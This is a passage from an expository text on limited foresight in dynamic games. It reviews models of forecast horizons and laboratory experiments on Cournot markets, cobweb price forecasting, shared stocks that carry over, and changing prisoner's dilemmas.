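The fish war illustrates the idea, although its payoffs aren't bounded. Suppose the countries know how the stock grows for the next 30 years, but after that anything could happen, from the end of fishing to an inexhaustible stock. These two extremes give the two formulas for W above, and with N = 30 they put each country's best catch this year between 8.6 and 9.4 per cent. If the countries set their catches in whole percentages, the best catch is 9 per cent regardless of what happens from year 31 on.

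Ties make this harder, because when two first choices are equally good, a tiny change in the remote future can make one better than the other. *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes* (Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues, 2005) studies a single decision-maker in the general case, where there may be several optimal first choices.

Garcia's result applies to Markov perfect equilibrium. When players also respond to past refusals, the remote future can matter however heavily they discount it. In the earlier example of a benefit that falls by 0.1 a period, players who see ten periods ahead and assume the benefit stays constant after that stop sharing ten periods sooner than players who hold the benefit fixed. Players who see 39 periods ahead never start sharing. With δ = 0.9, a payoff 39 periods away has a weight of less than 2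 per cent, but it still determines today's choice through backward induction.

### What the players have to know and compute

| | What a player must know | What has to be computed | What happens as foresight grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Islah and Light | How the population will move after each shock, for N periods | A population distribution for every possible sequence of shocks | Approaches rational expectations, but errors can rise first |
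| Jehiel (1995) | The next few moves after each action it could take | Little, if players learn the forecasts by playing | Hyperstable equilibria stay the same |
| Woodford | The economy's equations and the policy for k quarters, plus a learned value | k + 1 steps, starting from people with no foresight | Depends on how the central bank behaves |
| Garcia | The game up to the forecast horizon | An equilibrium of a finite game | Today's choice becomes exactly right |

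The models differ most in the second column of the table. Islah and Light offer their model as an answer to Moll's complaint that rational expectations demand too much calculation, and it is a good answer when N is small. But with two possible shocks per period, the number of distributions players need grows from 7 at N = 2 to 2,047 at N = 10 and about two million at N = 20. Jehiel's players can manage without this calculation, but they need a game that stays the same long enough to learn from, which is a serious limit when payoffs keep changing.

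Players may also need to know how far ahead their opponents look. Cutler and Staelin, in *When it Pays to Think about the Competition, and When it Doesn’t*, study pairs of players who take turns, look a few moves ahead and treat every later position as worth the same as the last one they can see. A player who sees four moves, counting the present one, doesn't need to know whether the opponent sees three or thirty, because it can't follow the opponent's reasoning beyond its own horizon. But if the opponent sees only one move, the player must know that to predict the opponent's move.

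Their simulations suggest that errors about an opponent's skill do less harm when the opponent is more skilled. If the effort of thinking counts against a player's payoff, overestimating the opponent never helps, but underestimating sometimes does. Rampal (2022), in *Limited Foresight Equilibrium*, allows for players who are unsure how far ahead their opponents can see and works out what they should believe.

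### Estimating foresight from behaviour

An observer can also try to infer from people's movements how far ahead they are looking. Armstrong, Park and colleagues (2024) do this for traffic in *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games*. They give each person or vehicle its own discount factor, assume that everyone's path is a best response to the others' paths, and search for the goals and discount factors that best reproduce the observed movements. They compare this method with an otherwise identical one that sets every discount factor to 1.

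Their first test used two simulated delivery robots, programmed to be short-sighted, that crossed paths at a crosswalk. In one representative run, the method recovered the robots' discount factors to within 0.3 per cent. The second test used drone footage of a real junction in Aachen, where two pedestrians and two cars interacted for about six and a half seconds. The new method reproduced the paths more accurately in both tests, and the average error fell by more than 33 per cent.

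Some of that improvement is expected, because the new method adjusts one extra number for each participant. The junction is the more informative test, since real people don't necessarily follow the model the researchers used to program the robots, though it is a single scene with four participants.

At the crosswalk, the two robots' paths hardly depended on their discount factors as long as these were similar and above about 0.5. The paths therefore revealed little about the discount factors, and Armstrong and colleagues had to add a mild presumption of far-sightedness to get stable estimates. They also modelled each participant as taking the others' whole paths as given, without considering how the others would react to a change of course. They did this to keep the calculation manageable, and they name it as a likely reason why some error remains at the real junction even without noise.

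As with the buyers of the fishing licence, caring little about the future differs from forecasting it badly. A driver who brakes late at a junction may care little about the next three seconds, or may care a great deal but expect the other car to keep its present speed. The estimate would be low in both cases. The difference matters to a robot car because signalling early that it is about to slow down would correct the second driver's forecast but wouldn't make the first driver less impatient.

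## What experiments show about how people forecast in changing games

Laboratory experiments can help separate impatience from poor forecasting. The experimenter sets the payoffs and the chance that the game will continue, and can pay people for accurate forecasts as well as for good decisions. But most experiments record only decisions, so there is more evidence that people act as if current conditions will last than that they actually expect them to.

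The fixed-parameter assumption fits some people in some games. It does worst when people know how the game will change.

### How much the last move counts

A player who holds an opponent's actions fixed looks only at the opponent's last move. In *Individual Learning in Normal Form Games*, Cheung and Friedman (1997) tested a model in which players predict an opponent's next move from a weighted average of past moves. Each move has γ times the weight of the one after it. When γ = 0, only the last move counts, as for Cournot's firms, and when γ = 1, all past moves count equally, as in fictitious play.

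In the earlier game, two players get 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. A player should choose A if the chance that the other will choose A is above one third. If the other has chosen A ten times and then B once, a player with γ = 1 puts that chance at 10/11, and one with γ = 0.5 puts it at about a half, so both choose A. A player with γ = 0 expects B and chooses B.

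Cheung and Friedman found large differences between people. Long memory described some players well, short memory described others, and the rest fell in between. Versions of the model that gave everyone the same γ fitted significantly worse and sometimes led to wrong conclusions. The example shows how that can happen. If half the players have γ = 0 and half have γ = 1, half switch to B after the single B, but if everyone has γ = 0.5, nobody switches.

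These estimates infer beliefs from choices, which is risky in a game like this one because a player who copies the other's last move switches to B, just like a player who predicts B and responds to it. In a market, the two would choose differently, because the best response to a rival's high output is low output.

### Four firms with a best-response button

In theory, four firms that each respond to last period's output never settle on steady outputs. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2002) set up such markets in *Stability of the Cournot Process*, with 48 people in groups of four. The price was 100 minus total output, each unit cost 1 to produce, and play lasted 40 periods. In equilibrium each firm produces 19.8, for a total of 79.2.

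The experiment made it easy for people to behave as the best-response theory predicts. The screen showed the others' total output from the last period, and a calculator button gave the most profitable response to any total a person typed in. People used the calculator in two periods out of three, on average.

Half the groups could change their output in every period. If every firm had always chosen the best response to the previous period, total output would eventually have alternated between 0 and 198. In the other groups, each firm had a one-in-three chance each period of having to repeat its last output, which in theory makes the market settle.

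| | Free to change every period | Sometimes unable to change |
|---|---|---|
| Average total output, last 20 periods | 84.0 | 82.6 |
| Standard deviation of the total, first half | 13.6 | 16.4 |
| Standard deviation of the total, second half | 8.2 | 10.0 |
| Moves exactly to the best response | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| Moves away from the best response | 21.5% | 26.4% |

Both kinds of market settled near the equilibrium, and their average output did not differ significantly. Most changes moved towards the best response, but few reached it.

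In the groups that were free to change, Huck and colleagues estimate that people put a weight of 0.43 on the best response to the last period, 0.32 on the average output of the other three firms, and almost none on the best response to all past outputs. Copying the average steadies a market because the total doesn't change if all four firms do it. By the earlier formula for firms that move only part of the way, a weight of 0.43 multiplies the total's distance from equilibrium by 1 − 2.5 × 0.43, or about −0.07, each period. That is close to the correlation of −0.04 that Huck and colleagues measured between one period's total and the next.

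*Learning in Cournot Oligopoly* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 1997), an earlier experiment, also found a mixture of behavior. Some people followed a best-response process, while others copied successful rivals when they had the information to do so, which made markets more competitive.

So people didn't act as the assumption says, but it is less clear what they expected. Someone who moves 40 per cent of the way to the best response may be adjusting cautiously while expecting rivals to repeat their output, or may expect rivals to cut back. The totals that people typed into the calculator might have helped to separate these two explanations, but the article reports only how often people used it.

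People do not always stabilize a market that is unstable in theory. Huck and colleagues discuss a two-firm experiment by Cox and Walker in which play converged to the equilibrium that is stable under best responses and almost never came near the unstable one. In five-firm markets run by Rassenti and co-authors, where firms had different costs, total output converged but individual outputs didn't.

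Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, found instability in another kind of game. Eight people each played continuously against the whole group. When they could change their strategies only gradually, the group moved in distinct cycles, with the size, speed and direction that standard learning models predict. Slow adjustment, which steadies a Cournot market, did not remove these cycles.

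### Paying people to predict a price

In learning-to-forecast experiments, participants state their forecasts directly. Many use the *cobweb market*, named after the path that prices trace on a supply-and-demand diagram. Production takes one period, so farmers must decide how many pigs to raise before they know the price. If they expect a high price, they raise many pigs and the price falls. Muth's market, described earlier, is an example.

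In the version used in *Learning in Cobweb Experiments* (Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues, 2003), participants acted as advisers who predicted the next price, between 0 and 10, for 50 periods, but produced nothing themselves. A computer turned the forecasts of six people into supply and found the price at which demand equaled supply, with a small random shock. An exact forecast earned 1,300 points, and the payment fell with the square of the error. The 108 participants, in 18 markets, didn't know the equations or that their forecasts affected the price.

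The markets differed in how strongly supply responded to expected prices. The table's second row is calculated from the paper's equations, and the third gives the range across the six markets of each type.

| | Stable | Unstable | Strongly unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor that multiplies a small gap from the equilibrium price if everyone repeats the last price | −0.87 | −1.96 | −7.75 |
| Variance of prices if everyone repeats the last price | about 1 | about 15 | about 16 |
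| Actual variance, last 25 periods | 0.29–0.32 | 0.26–0.60 | 0.66–3.32 |
| Variance under rational expectations | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Average points earned (61,242 under rational expectations) | 55,193 | 49,575 | 29,840 |

If everyone had repeated the last price, the two unstable types of market would have swung between about 1 and 9 forever. Instead, prices stayed much closer to equilibrium, and their average nearly always matched it. Prices also showed hardly any pattern from one period to the next, so participants could not easily have found a rule to exploit. The groups mostly avoided the predictable errors that had turned economists against simple forecasting rules.

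Unpredictable errors can still be large. In the strongly unstable markets, people earned less than half of what they would have earned with correct expectations. Even the mechanical rule of moving a forecast one fifth of the way towards the latest price would have earned them more (37,950 points) if everyone had followed it.

Prices are a poor guide to how many of the six people repeat the last price, follow a trend or adapt gradually. In a stable market, if two people always repeat the last price and the other four predict the equilibrium price, the variance rises only from 0.25 to about 0.27, too little to detect in 25 periods. In a strongly unstable market, one person who always repeats the last price causes a permanent cycle, even if the other five predict the equilibrium price. Small deviations from equilibrium are then multiplied by −7.75/6, or about −1.3, each period, and the price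 ends up alternating between roughly 5.4 and 6.4.

The experiment also provides little evidence on whether people hold the *market* fixed. Apart from the shocks, the supply and demand equations didn't change for 50 periods, so a forecaster would have been right to assume they were fixed. That forecaster would do well to predict the average of past prices, which brings the market close to equilibrium within about ten periods in the paper's simulations. It would have been a mistake to hold the last price fixed instead of the conditions that produced it. The epidemic forecasters faced a similar choice.

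Hommes and colleagues discuss two other experiments, in which people forecast series driven by outside factors. In Hey's experiment, each value depended on the previous one plus a random shock. He concluded that people tried to be rational, although their forecasts often looked like adjustments towards the latest value. In Kelley and Friedman's experiment, people predicted an orange juice price that depended on the weather and competing supply. The weights people gave to these two causes moved slowly but fairly consistently towards the true ones.

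### A shared stock that carries over

In the cobweb experiments, people only made forecasts. Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey (2016), in *The Dynamic Free Rider Problem*, studied decisions with lasting effects. In each period, everyone in a group received units to keep or put into a common stock. The stock never decayed, and in every period it paid each member four times its square root. After each period, the match continued with probability 0.75. Members could also take units out of the stock, up to an equal share each, in the *reversible* version but not in the *irreversible* one. The 129 participants played ten matches in groups of three or five.

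A player who ignores the future stops adding when one more unit brings back less than 1 today. An extra unit in a stock of g pays 2/√g, so that happens at g = 4. A player who counts every future period and expects the others to leave the stock alone divides that return by 1 − 0.75 and stops at 64. In the Markov perfect equilibrium of the reversible version, players see that the others will withdraw part of whatever they add, and they stop at about 7 or 6. (The first two benchmarks in the table are levels that a player would aim for. The other rows give the stock after about ten periods.)

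| | Reversible, groups of 3 | Reversible, groups of 5 | Irreversible, groups of 3 | Irreversible, groups of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player ignores the future | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Player expects others to leave the stock alone | 64 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Markov perfect equilibrium | 7.1 | 5.5 | 43.6 | 42.2 |
| Actual median | 16 | 26 | 306 | 350 |
| Best for the group | 576 | 800 | 576 | 800 |

In the reversible version, people first added too much and then took units out. About a third of all decisions were withdrawals. The stock ended far below 64, the level predicted for a player who expects the others to leave it alone. But the benchmarks for ignoring the future and for full foresight are too close together to tell from this result which one fits better.

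In the irreversible version they are far apart, and people did not stop at 4 but built stocks far beyond 64. Above 64, a player gains from adding a unit only if it leads others to add more, or if the player cares about the others. Both reasons may have applied. Battaglini and colleagues classify 79 per cent of people in the irreversible version as conditional cooperators, who contributed more after others had contributed more, against 27 per cent in the reversible version. A selfish player who expected the others' contributions to last would instead contribute less after they had contributed more, because there would be less reason to add to the stock.

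The excess also makes it hard to tell how far ahead people looked. A selfish player who counts N periods, including the present one, and expects nothing more from the others stops contributing once the stock reaches 64 × (1 − 0.75ᴺ)². That gives 4 for one period, 12 for two, 21 for three and 37 for five. A stock of 16 would suggest a horizon of two or three periods, but people may simply have been generous.

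To separate poor foresight from other causes of the excess, Battaglini and colleagues had another 54 people play a one-period version in which the payoff from the stock already included its equilibrium value in later periods. These players didn't have to forecast the future, but they still had to guess what the others would contribute in that period. For groups of three starting with an empty stock, the equilibrium contribution is about 2.4 units each. People contributed 6.5 on average in the one-period version and 9.5 in the full game, so more than half of the excess remained when they didn't have to forecast the future.

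### The same payoffs under three rules

Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, kept the payoffs in each state the same and varied only the rule of motion, which makes their study the most direct test of whether people hold the state fixed. Two players faced a prisoner's dilemma with a low state and a much better-paid high state, and each period led to another with probability 0.75. There were three rules:

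1. The game starts low, moves to high after both players share, and returns to low only after both refuse.
2. The game starts low, and after that a fair random draw chooses the state in every period.
3. A fair random draw chooses the state at the start, and it never changes.

Under every rule, a player who cares only about today does better by refusing, and refusing in both states is the only Markov perfect equilibrium. Players can therefore sustain sharing in equilibrium only with strategies that respond to past actions. In an "easy" version of the game, such strategies can sustain sharing in both states under all three rules. In a "difficult" version, a player who refused in the high state while the other shared earned 50 cents more than in the easy version, and the one who shared earned 50 cents less. Sharing in both states is an equilibrium in this version only under the first rule.

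An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose that in the high state two players who share get 6 each, two who refuse get 5 each, and one who refuses alone gets 10. In the low state, two who refuse get 1 each. If the state never changes, sharing forever is worth 24, and refusing alone, after which both players refuse, is worth 10 + 15 = 25. Under the first rule, the game also returns to the low state when both players refuse, so refusing is worth only 10 + 3.75 + 2.25 = 16. A player who assumes the state will stay high therefore refuses. A player who looks only two periods beyond the present also refuses, because the total loss from refusing does not exceed the gain until the third.

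In the easy version, people behaved in broadly similar ways under the first two rules. Making the game difficult hardly changed how often they shared under the first rule but substantially reduced sharing under the other two. Players who assumed the state would stay fixed would have behaved the same way under all three rules, so at least a good share of players took account of how it would change.

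However, the experimenters told people the exact rule, so the result supports the definition's exception for announced changes. It also counts against modellers who fix the state even when players know what changes it. It does not show how people behave when they must discover the rule themselves.

There is also evidence that people don't hold opponents' actions fixed. If they did, the discount factor would not affect their choices in the sharing game. Yet research on ordinary repeated dilemmas, which Vespa and Wilson summarise, shows that people share more when the game is more likely to continue. They also share less when they know which period will be the last than when chance decides it. People evidently expect others to respond to them, although they may think that the way others respond will stay the same.

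### What people learn from experience

Forecasters earned more with experience. In the stable cobweb markets, average earnings rose from 25,649 points in the first 25 periods to 29,545 in the last 25, when correct expectations would have earned 30,589. Earnings also rose in the unstable markets, but forecasters there closed less of the gap to correct expectations. These gains do not show that forecasters learned to look ahead, because they could have come from learning where the price usually lies.

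In the public-good game, experience did not change stocks in the reversible version. In the irreversible version, groups built larger stocks in later matches, which moved them further from the Markov perfect equilibrium and closer to what was best for the group. Participants probably learned that others reciprocate.

People also carried lessons between unrelated situations. When the state never changed, Vespa and Wilson's low-state matches were identical in the easy and difficult versions, and people shared about equally often in them at first. As the session went on, those who had also played in the difficult high state shared less in the low one. When chance chose the state, many pairs shared early on in the low state, but if one player refused to share in the high state, the pair cooperated less afterwards in both. A player who holds the current payoffs fixed would have no reason to change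 behaviour in an identical game, so experience with other games must affect behaviour some other way, perhaps through people's expectations of each other.

The studies disagree about whether people respond only to the current state or also to what others did before. *Experimenting with Equilibrium Selection in Dynamic Games* (Vespa and Wilson, 2017) found that people tended towards conditional cooperation in simple dynamic games, whereas play in the reversible public-good game ended near its Markov perfect equilibrium. One explanation is that cooperation is harder in more complex games. Battaglini and colleagues point to an experiment by Vespa on using up a shared resource, in which people could cooperate when they had two actions but not when they had three. The irreversible public-good game doesn't fit this explanation well, because people could contribute any amount within their means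 and most still responded to what others had done.

This disagreement may matter less for predicting how a market will behave under new conditions. Salz and Vespa (2020), in *Estimating Dynamic Games of Oligopolistic Competition*, had people play a game in which firms enter and leave a market. They estimated the firms' payoffs on the assumption that play followed a Markov perfect equilibrium, predicted behaviour under changed conditions, and then ran those conditions in the laboratory. In most cases, collusion caused only modest errors in the predictions. The same procedure would be a good test of the fixed-parameter assumption, because the modeller would have to choose which quantities players hold fixed before seeing how they behave under the new conditions.
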